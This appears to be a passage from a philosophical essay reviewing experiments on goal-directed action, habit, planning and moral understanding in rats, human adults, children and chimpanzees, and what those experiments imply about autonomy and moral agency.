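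The timing of the test also matters. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained groups of rats for 2, 8 or 16 days and found that only the 8-day group responded to devaluation. Someone who had tested only the other two groups might have concluded that rats cannot act for goals.

### Stored and computed values

Suppose an animal presses a lever and, half the time, gets a reward worth 10 to it. The animal could learn to value pressing in two ways, which computer scientists call model-free and model-based learning.

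In model-free learning, the animal keeps a single number for the act and adjusts it after each attempt. If Q is the stored value, r is the worth of what the animal has just received, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, the adjustment is

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

A rewarded press moves Q towards 10, and an unrewarded press moves it towards 0. With enough practice, Q settles at around 5. Q does not encode which food the lever gives or how often it gives food.

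In model-based learning, the animal stores what the act leads to and works out the value when it needs it. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by what that outcome is worth now, and adds up the results:

$$V(\text{act}) = \sum_{\text{outcomes}} P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{act}) \times \text{present worth}$$

Before devaluation, this gives (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5, the same as the stored value, so watching the animal press during training might not show which method it uses.

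Now the food makes the animal sick, and the food's worth drops from 10 to 0. The computed value becomes (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 0) = 0, so the animal has no reason to press. The stored value is still 5, because only a new press could change it.

The same arithmetic shows what would go wrong if the experimenter delivered rewards during the test. Suppose a second lever gives a different food, which is also worth 10 and comes half the time, and this food keeps its value. The table uses a learning rate of 0.1.

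| | Lever with the spoiled food | Lever with the good food |
|---|---|---|
| Either value, before devaluation | 5 | 5 |
| Computed value, just after devaluation | 0 | 5 |
| Stored value, just after devaluation | 5 | 5 |
| Stored value after ten presses, no food delivered | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Stored value after ten presses, food delivered as before | 1.7 | about 5 |

If the levers still deliver food, an animal that relies only on stored values comes to prefer the lever with the good food, just as a goal-directed animal does. If they deliver no food, its stored values for the two levers fall together, so any early preference for the lever that used to deliver the good food must come from something else.

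Molinero's coin test is open to this problem because the students went on receiving coins while the researchers tested them. A student could store one value for pressing and another for waiting. If a coin is worth 10, the value of pressing would stay at 6 while the value of waiting rose from 0 towards 9, so she would stop pressing without any belief about what caused the coins. The students' ratings suggest that, as a group, they did notice the change in what caused the coins, but rats cannot give such ratings.

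In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) examined whether people who compute values also respond to devaluation. In their first experiment, 90 people repeatedly chose between two pictures. Each picture led to its own "coin box" 70% of the time and to the other picture's box 30% of the time. Suppose someone picks the first picture, lands in the second picture's box instead, and finds a coin there. If she relies on stored values, she will tend to pick the first picture again, because it led to a coin. If she uses her knowledge of where the pictures usually lead, she will tend to switch to the second.

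Each participant played separate games for gold coins and silver coins. After 200 trials, the researchers announced that the container for one kind of coin was full, so further coins of that kind were worthless. Each choice still cost one cent. People who had used the layout more during training were better at giving up the worthless game. A stronger tendency to repeat rewarded choices made no detectable difference.

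This supports the idea that goal-directed action relies on computed values, but not the idea that human habits are stored values, because people who relied more on stored values were not noticeably worse at stopping.

### What a failed test shows

An agent can fail the devaluation test because its habit is strong, its goal-directed control is weak, or both. Gillan and colleagues note that the test cannot distinguish these causes. An agent can also fail because the experimenter has misjudged what it wants. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of rats that have learned to work for sugar water while hungry. Thirst changes how hard they work for it only if they have previously tasted both the sugar water and their food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who expects thirst alone to change how much the rats want the sugar water could easily conclude that rats without this experience have no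 goal.

Human adults often fail such tests. People who drive abroad have to overcome the habit of keeping to their usual side of the road. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat it there even when it was stale. In a meeting room, the strength of the habit made no such difference. These people can still act for goals, so a failed test shows at most that one action, in one setting, was not controlled by its outcome.

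Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that Adams's result carries over to people, whose actions also become less sensitive to devaluation with practice. Their participants pressed keys for two snacks and then ate one until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day cut back on pressing for that snack, but those who had trained for three days carried on.

De Wit and colleagues tried to produce such habits in five experiments and failed each time. In two of them, people pressed pedals to avoid electric shocks or loud noises, and the researchers then disconnected the source of one shock or noise. In the shock experiment, people responded 74% less to the signal for the disconnected shock and only 2% less to the other signal. The length of training made no significant difference. A third experiment used coins that lost their value in an imaginary stock market crash.

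The last two experiments repeated Tricomi's procedure, in New York and in Amsterdam. In New York, participants who trained for one day pressed 1,897 times on average, and those who trained for three days pressed 8,642 times. In Amsterdam the averages were 2,105 and 11,407. In both cities the one-day and three-day groups responded equally well to devaluation. The Amsterdam researchers then asked participants to respond quickly and only for the snack they preferred. Participants made about 22 of a possible 27 presses for that snack and fewer than three for the other.

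People in all five experiments still made some responses for things they no longer wanted, which could be a sign of habit. But extra practice did not reliably increase these responses. Perhaps the training was too short, since one diary study that de Wit and colleagues cite found that a new everyday habit took 66 days to form on average. Or perhaps the participants did form habits and overrode them. If so, whether an adult governs herself may depend more on her ability to interrupt a habit that no longer serves her than on how many of her actions are habitual.

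Molinero and colleagues also found no effect of extra practice in three experiments with the coin test. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* reports that repetition did not make responses more habitual, although people said their responses felt more automatic. It adds that researchers have not always replicated the effect in rats either.

Eva Pool's team and Rani Gera's team each repeated Tricomi's experiment and found no difference between short and long training. Most participants in both groups did not adjust to devaluation at all. Both teams suggested that the task is so good at creating habits that one day of training is enough.

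Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it on the spot, so they might have been saving it for later. Some may have been too embarrassed to eat until they were full, and others may have pressed keys because they were bored. To avoid these problems, the researchers replaced the snacks with money and made one outcome cost the participant money. Among 107 students, extra training again had no effect, but this time most adjusted to the change. Habit-like responses were more common among students who had misunderstood the instructions.

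When the team reanalysed the earlier data, they found that habit-like responding also depended on how well the devaluation had worked. They had not planned this analysis, but the result is consistent with their planned experiment, and their explanation seems more likely than the idea that habits reach full strength in a day.

Hurrying people is the clearest way to make them respond out of habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which participants responded out of habit when they had to answer very quickly, but followed their goals when they had longer to prepare. The same person can therefore fail and pass the test within one experiment.

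### An agent that only looks things up

Passing the test does not prove that an agent has expectations and desires. A machine that contains only an enormous table could also pass, if a programmer had paired every history of events that could occur during the experiment with a suitable movement. For example, the row for "pressing produced pellets, the pellets caused nausea, and the lever is back" would contain the movement "stay still". A longer experiment would only require a longer table, so no finite series of tests could expose the machine. Bennett's requirement of many means to one end would not obviously exclude it either, since the rows that lead to food might have nothing else in common.

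The table is implausible as a rival explanation of what rats do, because it needs an entry for every possible history. If each trial records only whether the pigeon pecked, its 40 trials have about 1.1 trillion possible histories, and 300 such trials have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. An animal that computes values needs to store only what its actions lead to and what it currently likes. But the table shows that calling an action "goal-directed" is a claim about how the agent produces it, and that behaviour is only evidence for that claim. Heyes and Dickinson accept something like this. They say that no single experiment settles the question and defend their criteria as useful in practice.

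The programmer had to work out in advance which movements would suit which histories, so the machine's apparent foresight is the programmer's. Natural selection could fill in a small table in a similar way, giving a wasp suitable responses to a small larva, an empty larder or a parasite, because her ancestors met all of these many times. It is unlikely to have given a rat a specific response to a metal lever that produces vanilla-flavoured sugar water after that sugar water has made the rat ill. Artificial tasks of this kind are therefore better evidence of a goal than natural ones.

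A more serious challenge comes from a simpler explanation. After falling ill, a rat might avoid the lever just because it associates the lever with the food, and not because it expects pressing to produce that food. An experimenter can test this by having the rat push a single lever in one direction for one food and in the other direction for another. If the rat avoids only one direction after falling ill, a dislike of the lever cannot explain its behaviour.

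### A procedure for telling them apart

An experimenter who wants to know what kind of flexibility an animal's behaviour has could proceed as follows:

1. Interfere while the movement is under way, as Lorenz and Tinbergen did when they took away the goose's egg. If the animal adjusts, this rules out a movement that runs to its end regardless. The adjustment could still be a simple response to a stimulus.
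2. Change which behaviour earns the reward, over many trials. If the animal's behaviour shifts accordingly, this rules out a routine that experience cannot alter. It does not rule out habit.
3. Block the usual way of getting the outcome. If the animal uses a suitable new method at the first attempt, this counts against a single fixed response. If it succeeds only after many failures, trial and error is a sufficient explanation.
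4. Make the outcome at least as likely without the act as with it. If the animal persists after plenty of experience of the change, a belief that the act helps probably does not explain what it is doing. If it stops, it may have noticed the change, or the rewards may have taught it to wait.
5. Devalue the outcome away from the place of training, and check that each individual has really stopped wanting it. Then test without rewards, and compare the result with an action whose outcome is still good. If the animal cuts back only on the action with the devalued outcome, this rules out a habit and a stored value as the whole explanation.
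6. If the animal does not cut back, repeat the devaluation test with different amounts of training, with two actions to choose between, and with more time to respond. A single pass shows that the animal can act for a goal and that the earlier failure was probably a habit. If it fails under all these conditions, it probably cannot act for a goal in this task, though it might still do so in another.

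## Tests of goal-directed action and moral understanding in children

Nearly every child grows up to be a moral agent, but people disagree about when this happens. Semler thinks toddlers are not yet moral agents, while Andrews counts young children as limited ones. If moral agency requires autonomy, it would help to know when children become autonomous. Psychologists have no test for autonomy itself, but they can test narrower abilities that an autonomous moral agent might need, such as acting for a goal, recognising what other people are trying to do, understanding that beliefs can be false, and telling moral rules from other rules. The ages at which children start to pass these tests range from about six months to the early teens.

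### Acting for a goal

A devaluation test needs no spoken answers, so it works with children who can barely talk. In 2008 Ulrike Klossek, James Russell and Anthony Dickinson gave one to children aged 18 to 48 months. Each child learned to touch two icons on a screen, each of which played clips from a different cartoon. The researchers then played clips from one cartoon over and over, which usually makes a young child tire of it. Afterwards they gave the child both icons again with the clips switched off. Children of two and over tended to choose the icon for the other cartoon, but the youngest children did not.

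The youngest had probably tired of the repeated cartoon too, since children across the age range preferred the icon for the fresh cartoon when the icons still played clips. So the youngest children behaved like an agent with stored values, which has to see the dull clip again before it turns away from the icon. A simpler explanation is that many children in this study, as Klossek and colleagues mention, stopped responding almost as soon as the clips stopped, which left them little chance to show a preference.

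Their 2011 study dealt with this problem by starting each clip after anywhere from one to five touches, so that the children got used to touches that did nothing. It involved 42 children aged three and four from nurseries around Cambridge, England, in two groups of 21. Touching a red butterfly on the screen played clips from one cartoon, and touching a green butterfly played clips from another. One group always saw both butterflies and could touch either. The other group saw one butterfly at a time, in a mixed order. Both groups watched about ten clips from each cartoon. The researchers then showed three clips from one of the cartoons five times, brought back both butterflies, and switched off the clips for one minute.

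Children who had trained with a choice touched the butterfly linked to the fresh cartoon more than the other one. Children who had trained with one butterfly at a time touched both about equally. The test screen might have confused this second group, who had never seen the two butterflies together, but they touched the butterfly linked to the fresh cartoon about as often as the choice group did (0.32 times a second, compared with 0.35). The evidence that the groups differed is fairly modest, because a gap this large would turn up by chance in about 4% of such experiments if the type of training made no difference.

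The correlation view of habits in rats would also explain this result. A child who sees only one butterfly at a time never finds out what happens when she leaves it alone, so she may come to touch any butterfly that appears.

Klossek and colleagues could not tell whether the children in the one-butterfly group had first acted for a goal and then formed a habit, or had never acted for a goal in this task. Adams's rats needed several hundred rewards to form a habit, and these children had only about twenty. Ben Kenward's team found that even two-year-olds responded to devaluation after training with a single action, though with a different procedure. The children who failed may therefore have been able to act for goals.

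### Planning in a space game

Much older children can fail a test that seems to measure the same thing. In *From Creatures of Habit to Goal-Directed Learners*, Decker, Otto and colleagues (2016) found model-based choice in adolescents and adults but not in children aged 8 to 12.

Their participants played a game about collecting space treasure, which has the same logic as Gillan's game with coin boxes. On each turn, the player picks one of two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes lands on the other one. On the planet, the player asks one of two aliens for treasure, and each alien's chance of giving some drifts slowly during the game. A player who finds treasure after an unusual flight tends to switch ships if she takes into account which planet each ship usually flies to.

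Potter, Bryce and Hartley (2017), in *Cognitive components underpinning the development of model-based learning*, used the same game with 19 children aged 9 to 12, 22 adolescents and 23 adults. They estimated how strongly finding treasure made people choose the same ship again, and how much this depended on whether the ship had made its usual flight. The type of flight should affect the next choice only for players who use the game's layout.

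| | Children | Adolescents | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of treasure on repeating a choice | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| How much that effect depended on the flight | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

The children repeated rewarded choices about as much as the other participants did, but their estimated tendency to plan, 0.07, was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 19 children, so the study could have missed a weak tendency to plan.

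Two-year-olds can act for a goal in the butterfly task, while ten-year-olds show no sign of planning in the space game, probably because the tasks differ in difficulty. A child with two butterflies has to remember which one plays which cartoon and notice that she is tired of one of the cartoons. In the space game, she has to keep track of four aliens, remember which flights are unusual, and credit a ship she did not choose for treasure she has just found. She has three seconds for each choice. Potter and colleagues suggest that the age at which people shift to model-based choice depends partly on how complex the task is.

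In *Computational and behavioral markers of model-based decision making in childhood*, Smid, Kool and colleagues (2023) provide good evidence that young children can plan. They changed an earlier game so that planning brought larger rewards. Their version has four ships in two fixed pairs, and each ship always flies to the same planet. If a player takes the blue ship to the red planet and finds a lot of treasure, she should also value the orange ship in the other pair more highly, because it flies to the red planet too. An agent with only stored values would raise its value for the blue ship alone. Among 85 children aged 5 to 11, even the youngest showed signs of model-based choice, and it increased with age.

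Unlike adults, the children did not reliably plan more on turns when the treasure was worth five times as much. In *Neurocognitive basis of model-based decision making and its metacontrol in childhood*, a further study of 69 children aged 6 to 13, Smid, Ganesan and colleagues (2023) found that adjusting planning to the stakes was correlated with performance on a test of inhibition, the ability to hold back an automatic response, but planning itself was not. Perhaps children can plan fairly early and only later become good at deciding when planning is worth the effort.

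The phrase "creatures of habit" is therefore probably too strong for Decker's children. *Maturation of striatal dopamine supports the development of habitual behavior through adolescence* notes, in line with Gillan's results, that little evidence links model-free choice to habits. A ten-year-old who ignores the layout of the game may still pick a ship because she wants treasure.

### Recognising what other people are trying to do

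Andrews lists the ability to tell intentional from unintentional actions among those that might serve the same purpose as autonomy. To tell them apart, a child has to recognise what someone else is trying to do. Infants cannot explain what they see, so psychologists measure how long infants look at it, assuming that they look longer at things they did not expect.

In 1995 György Gergely and colleagues showed 12-month-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers removed the barrier. The small circle then either jumped as before or went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times and had never seen the straight path. A comparison group, which had watched the same jump with the barrier out of the way, showed no such difference. Gergely's team concluded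 that infants expect an agent to take a sensible route to its goal. An infant could base this expectation on the goal, the obstacle and the path alone, without any idea that agents have beliefs or desires.

Experiments with human hands have produced similar results in younger infants. In Amanda Woodward's 1998 experiments, six-month-olds watched a hand repeatedly grasp one of two objects. After the objects were swapped, the infants looked longer when the hand reached to the old place for the other object than when it reached to the new place for the same object, which suggests that they saw the object as the goal of the reach.

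"Unwilling or unable" tests come closer to the distinction Andrews has in mind. Tanya Behne and colleagues (2005) had an adult pass toys to infants and then fail to hand one over. Sometimes the adult teasingly pulled the toy back, and sometimes she tried to pass it but dropped it, so the infant ended up without the toy either way. From nine months, infants were more impatient with the teasing adult, for example by reaching more or looking away, but six-month-olds reacted in much the same way to both. The older infants may simply have found it more frustrating to watch someone pull a toy away, so their impatience need not be an early form of blame.

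To help someone, a toddler has to recognise the person's goal and act on it. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello gave 24 children aged 18 months the chance to help an adult with ten everyday problems. In one, a man hanging up towels dropped a clothes peg and reached for it without success. In the comparison condition, he threw the peg down on purpose. The toddlers handed him the peg more often when he had dropped it by accident, so they were not just passing him things as a game. Twenty-two of them helped at least once, usually within seconds, although the researchers gave them no reward or praise.

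In *Goal attributions and instrumental helping at 14 and 24 months of age*, Hobbs and Spelke (2015) found that helping has limits at younger ages. They first used Woodward's method, with a ball and a teddy bear, to confirm that 14-month-olds recognise which object an adult is reaching for. Then they moved both objects to where the adult could neither see nor reach them, and she asked the child for help. The 14-month-olds willingly handed her something, but they did not reliably pick the object she had reached for earlier, whereas 24-month-olds did. The younger children chose correctly only if the adult was looking at the object and reaching for it as she asked.

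Infants seem to recognise a goal at six months when researchers measure where they look, but they may not use the same information to help someone until well into their second year. Hobbs and Spelke think 14-month-olds may not understand that a person can still want something after she stops reaching for it. The infants may also have a limited idea of what helping is.

Another experiment tested whether children understand that other people's wants can differ from their own. Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik (1997) had an adult show that she liked one food and disliked another, contrary to the child's own taste, and then ask for some. Children of 18 months gave her the food she liked, while children of 14 months gave her the food they liked themselves. Hobbs and Spelke add that later studies found this ability fragile even in the older toddlers. The result matters for moral agency because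 someone who cannot separate another person's wants from her own will often fail to help, however kind she is.

None of these tests shows why toddlers help. A toddler who hands back a peg may want the man to be better off, but she may also enjoy finishing a job or joining in with adults. Only some of these motives would justify praising her for kindness.

### Understanding false beliefs

The standard test of theory of mind in children comes from Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner (1983). Children hear a story in which a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in one cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to another. The children then have to say where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. To answer correctly, they have to set aside what they know and go by what Maxi believes.

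Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julianne Watson combined the results of 178 false-belief studies in 2001. At two and a half, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time, much worse than guessing. At about three years and eight months they were right half the time, and after that most passed. Children in some countries passed earlier than in others, but performance improved with age in the same way everywhere. These results are the basis for the common claim that children understand false beliefs at about four.

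Some psychologists think infants understand false beliefs much earlier than the standard test suggests, and that the test is hard because it requires language and self-control. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when an adult searched in a place that did not match her false belief. Other teams have had mixed success repeating such results.

Children's understanding of false beliefs affects how they blame others. In a 2011 study, Melanie Killen and colleagues told children about a pupil who throws away a paper bag while tidying up, without knowing that a classmate's cupcake is inside. Children who failed false-belief tests were more likely to think that the pupil had meant to do something bad. These children can recognise harm and object to it, but they are poor at recognising one of the most common excuses, that the person did not know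 they were causing harm.

A three-year-old who fails the false-belief test may still be a moral agent. If she snatches a toy from a crying friend, she does not need to understand false belief to see that her friend is upset. Passing the test also does not show that a child can examine her own motives, because the questions are about where somebody else will look for a piece of chocolate.

### Moral rules and conventional rules

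Elliot Turiel, a developmental psychologist, tested moral understanding by asking children about broken rules, such as when a child hits another at nursery or comes to nursery in pyjamas. The interviewer asks whether each act would be all right if the teacher allowed it, or at another school with no rule against it. Young children tend to say that pyjamas would then be fine but hitting would still be wrong, because it hurts. Turiel concluded that they distinguish conventional rules from moral rules, which concern harm, fairness and rights and do not depend on anyone's authority. Judith Smetana and others found the beginnings of this distinction in children of about three.

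Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues (2007) argued that the distinction between moral and conventional rules looks clear only because researchers had relied on a narrow range of examples, mostly things that children do at school. They asked adults to judge harmful acts in other settings, such as a ship's officer whipping a drunken sailor. Participants were much more willing to accept the whipping if it happened three hundred years ago, when it was common and legal, than if it happened recently. They therefore treated a rule against serious harm as dependent on time and custom, as conventional rules are.

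Paulo Sousa and colleagues replied that people who accept the historical whipping may not see it as unjust, and so it is not the kind of harm Turiel's theory covers. This is a fair defence, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers must find out whether participants think a harm is unjust before counting it as a moral case. The results from Kelly and Stich's team cast doubt on the conclusion that three-year-olds who answer this way about hitting have grasped a general difference between moral rules and all others, but not on the answers themselves, since the team questioned adults.

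A child can also give the right answers about a rule without caring much about keeping it. In 1988 Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian told children about a child who steals sweets. Most four-year-olds knew that stealing is wrong, but they expected the thief to feel good. By about eight, most expected the thief to feel bad. The four-year-olds may have been describing how thieves feel, not how they would feel themselves. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a child who knows a rule also has a motive for keeping it.

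### Whether infants prefer helpers

Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported in 2007 that social evaluation starts long before children can answer questions. Infants watched a wooden character with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. A helper pushed it up, and a hinderer pushed it down. Given a choice between the two, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

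Damian Scarf and colleagues objected that the climber bounced happily at the top of the hill after the helper pushed it there, so infants may just like whichever character is associated with bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, responded with experiments that compared the effect of bouncing with that of a social cue, the direction of the climber's gaze. Infants' preference for the helper depended on the climber looking towards its goal, the top of the hill, which should not have mattered if they cared only about bouncing.

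Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the preference. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice repeated a version in which a puppet struggles to open a box. In the original, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper, but neither repetition found a reliable preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, took detailed advice from Hamlin and used animated videos of the hill scene. Of their 32 infants, 16 reached for the helper.

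The largest test so far comes from ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant study together. In *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues report results from 37 laboratories on five continents. They tested 1,018 infants and analysed data from 567, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. Of the infants who saw the climber, 49.34% chose the helper. Other infants saw the same pushes applied to an inanimate object, and 55.85% of them chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50% or from the other.

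In the original 2007 study, 26 of 28 infants (93%) chose the helper. The ManyBabies study would easily have detected an effect near that size, so the 2007 result was almost certainly a large overestimate, at least for the hill scene. Infants could still have a smaller preference, or one that appears later or shows up better in other tests. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) found that 11-month-olds looked more at a helper than at a hinderer in a scene about a ball. It suggests that this scene may produce a stronger effect than the hill scene, and that looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach.

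Even a firm preference for helpers would be weak evidence of moral understanding. An infant could prefer a helper because helpers are useful, without thinking that the helper did anything right.

### Comparing the tests

The table gives the age at which children usually start to pass each test. These ages are only roughly comparable. For false beliefs, "about four" means more than half of children answer correctly by then. For tests that measure looking time, the age is that of the youngest group whose average looking times differed, though many infants in that group may not show the difference.

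| Test | Ability it measures | Typical age | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devaluation with cartoon clips | Acting for an outcome one wants now | About 2, depending on the training | That the child could question what she wants |
| Space treasure game | Planning with knowledge of where choices lead | Adolescence in Decker's version, 5 in the simpler version | That she plans in ordinary life, or plans for good ends |
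| Looking at moving shapes or reaching hands | Recognising a goal | 6 to 12 months | That she can use this knowledge when she acts |
| Unwilling or unable | Telling refusal from failure | 9 months | That she blames anyone |
| Helping with a simple task | Acting on someone else's goal | 14 to 18 months | That she helps for the other person's sake |
| Maxi and the chocolate | Understanding that a belief can be false | About 4 | That she examines her own beliefs and motives |
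| Moral and conventional rules | Judging some acts wrong whatever the authorities say | About 3 to 4 | That the judgement moves her to act |
| Choosing a helper or a hinderer | Evaluating how others behave | Disputed | That she thinks helping is right |

### Why no single test measures autonomy

All of these tests concern competency rather than authenticity, the requirement that the motives be the agent's own. In the cartoon experiments, for instance, the researchers needed clips that children would work to see, and it made no difference why the children liked them. Suppose an advertiser has made a child crave one cartoon by playing on her fear of being left out. If she watches it until she is tired of it, she will turn to the other butterfly and pass the test as easily as any other child.

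Combining the tests and calling a child autonomous once she passes all of them would cover more of the competency side, but a psychologist would still have to decide which tests to include. A child of three and a half, for example, can act for a goal, helps people, and probably says that hitting is wrong even when the teacher allows it. She is slightly more likely than not to be wrong about where Maxi will look, and she would almost certainly not plan in Decker's game. Whether she counts as autonomous depends on whether autonomy requires an understanding of belief or skill at planning under uncertainty, and more results from these tests would not settle that.

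The estimated ages also change when researchers simplify a test or study more children. Model-based choice seemed to begin in adolescence until Smid and Kool's team simplified the game and found it in five-year-olds. Social evaluation seemed to begin by six months until larger studies failed to find it. A philosopher who had used either of the original estimates to decide when children become moral agents would have had to revise the answer.

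*Moral Agency*, a philosophy thesis (Nailer, 2022), distinguishes two kinds of moral agency, whose signs appear at different ages. A *basic* moral agent can have desires about other people's mental states, such as wanting someone not to be in pain, and can act well or badly because of them. Nailer argues that this requires the ability to think about situations other than the present one, and takes pretend play and recognising oneself in a mirror as signs of it. Both appear at about 18 months. A *flexible* moral agent can also use moral reasons to guide her actions, which includes justifying them and trying to become a better person. This requires an understanding of how minds represent the world, and Nailer takes theory of mind and self-control as signs that a child has it, at about three and a half at the earliest.

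The two-year gap comes entirely from the definitions, since Nailer relies on the same research in both cases. A two-year-old who comforts a crying friend can deserve some praise on the basic account, but it would be pointless to ask her to justify what she did. Nailer also argues that a basic moral agent need not endorse her motives or control her actions. If so, a toddler could be a basic moral agent before she is autonomous.

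## What the tests show about apes

Most of Andrews's evidence for ape autonomy comes from experiments with chimpanzees, some of which use the same methods as the infant studies. Since Andrews wrote, psychologists have tested whether chimpanzees change their minds when a clue turns out to be misleading.

### Moving shapes

In 2004 Claudia Uller repeated Gergely's barrier experiment with four infant chimpanzees, aged five to eleven months, at a research centre in Louisiana. This time a block jumped over the barrier to reach a ball, and Uller removed the barrier after four showings. Each infant saw both the main version and the comparison version, several weeks apart. The table shows how many seconds, out of about ten, they looked at each path on average.

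| | Old curved path | New straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier had been in the way | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Barrier had been out of the way | 2.7 | 5.7 |

All four infant apes showed this pattern in both versions of the test. When the barrier had been in the way, they looked longer at the familiar path, as Gergely's human infants had.

Uller tested only four infants, which is a very small sample. If each infant had been equally likely to prefer either path, all four would have preferred the curved one in the first version about one time in 16. Uller had also retracted an earlier version with adult chimpanzees because the trials had varied in length. Петрова (2026), in *Шимпанзе наделили агентностью виртуальных животных*, reported that chimpanzees treated virtual animals as agents but barely reacted to moving geometric shapes, which is a reason to repeat Uller's test with a larger group. Uller concluded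 only that chimpanzees may be disposed to detect goals, and thought it too early to say whether they understand intentions.

### Unwilling and unable people

Call, Hare and colleagues (2004), in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, gave chimpanzees the kind of test that Behne's team gave infants. Without training, the chimpanzees produced more behaviour, and left the testing station earlier, when a person was unwilling to give them food than when he tried but could not. Andrews describes the extra behaviour as begging, while Beauchamp and Wobber describe it as protest. Leaving early makes sense on either reading, since waiting is unlikely to help when the person has decided not to give food.

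*Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (Call and Tomasello, 2008) reviewed several kinds of experiment and found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand the goals and intentions of others. Any single experiment could reasonably be explained another way. A person who teases moves differently from a person who fumbles, so a chimpanzee might have learned that food tends to follow some movements and not others, without any idea of what the person is trying to do. This explanation becomes less plausible as different methods produce the same result.

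In *Do Chimpanzees Know What Others Can and Cannot Do?*, Vonk and Subiaul (2009) reached a less favourable conclusion about a related ability. Seven chimpanzees could beg from either of two people, only one of whom seemed able to deliver a tray of food. The person needed legs to push the tray if it was on the floor, or arms to hand it over if it was on their lap. In the first of five experiments, a barrier hid one person's legs and the other person's arms. A chimpanzee that understood the problem should have chosen a different person for each task, but the chimpanzees preferred the person with hidden arms in both.

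The other experiments varied how close each person was, how much of the body was hidden, whether the person was touching the tray, and whether the barriers actually blocked the person's limbs. The chimpanzees seemed to rely on cues such as closeness and contact with the tray. When Vonk and Subiaul made these cues useless, the chimpanzees chose at random.

Andrews replies that neither person was incapable, because both could have reached around the barriers. A chimpanzee that noticed this would have had no reason to prefer either person. This is a good explanation of the random choices, but not of the steady preference for the person with hidden arms. Vonk and Subiaul also report that the chimpanzees did not learn to pay attention to which limbs were visible, even after considerable training.

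A better reply would be that the experiment tests a different ability from telling intentional from unintentional action. Someone can see that a man dropped a grape by accident without working out what he could push if his legs were behind a board. Andrews cannot easily say this, because she holds that telling intentional from unintentional action requires an understanding of capability. That premise is probably too strong. An animal needs some grasp of what failing looks like, but not a general understanding of what arms and legs can do.

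### Changing their minds

In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested how chimpanzees handle conflicting evidence, more than a decade after Andrews wrote. The chimpanzees lived at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda, and 15 to 23 of them took part in each of five experiments, according to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?*. A researcher hid food in one of several boxes and gave the chimpanzee a clue. The chimpanzee chose a box, received a second clue that favoured another one, and could then choose again. Seeing the food was a strong clue, and hearing something rattle was a weak one.

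The chimpanzees tended to switch when the second clue was stronger than the first and to stay when it was weaker. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, gives figures for what appear to be several of the same experiments. Two of them tested the effect of clue order with 15 chimpanzees. In each, if order had no effect, a difference as large as the observed one would occur by chance less than once in a thousand such experiments. The chimpanzees were therefore not using a simple rule such as "follow the latest clue".

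A further experiment, with 22 chimpanzees, removed the support for their first choice without giving new support to the other. Each chimpanzee heard a rattle in one box and chose it. The researcher then took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. In a visual version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass, and the researcher revealed either a picture of an apple or a clear screen. The chimpanzees switched more often after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear screen. The leaf control shows that they were not switching just because they had found something inedible in the box.

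Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees evaluated the evidence metacognitively, meaning that they thought about their own thinking. Jan Engelmann, one of the team, says in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that the behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in the study, agrees, but he leaves open what the reflection is like and suggests that chimpanzees may think mainly in pictures.

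But a chimpanzee could arrive at the right choice by thinking only about apples, stones and noises. Suppose there are two boxes, each equally likely to hold the apple. An apple always rattles when the researcher shakes its box. One box in ten also contains a stone, which rattles too. After a rattle from the first box, the probability that it holds the apple is

$$P(\text{apple} \mid \text{rattle}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.91$$

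Once the stone comes out, the chimpanzee knows that the box would have rattled with or without an apple:

$$P(\text{apple} \mid \text{rattle, stone}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.5$$

The chimpanzee would now switch if it had even a slight reason to prefer the second box. A leaf would have left the probability at 0.91. The calculation doesn't refer to beliefs, so an animal could do something like it without noticing that it had a belief.

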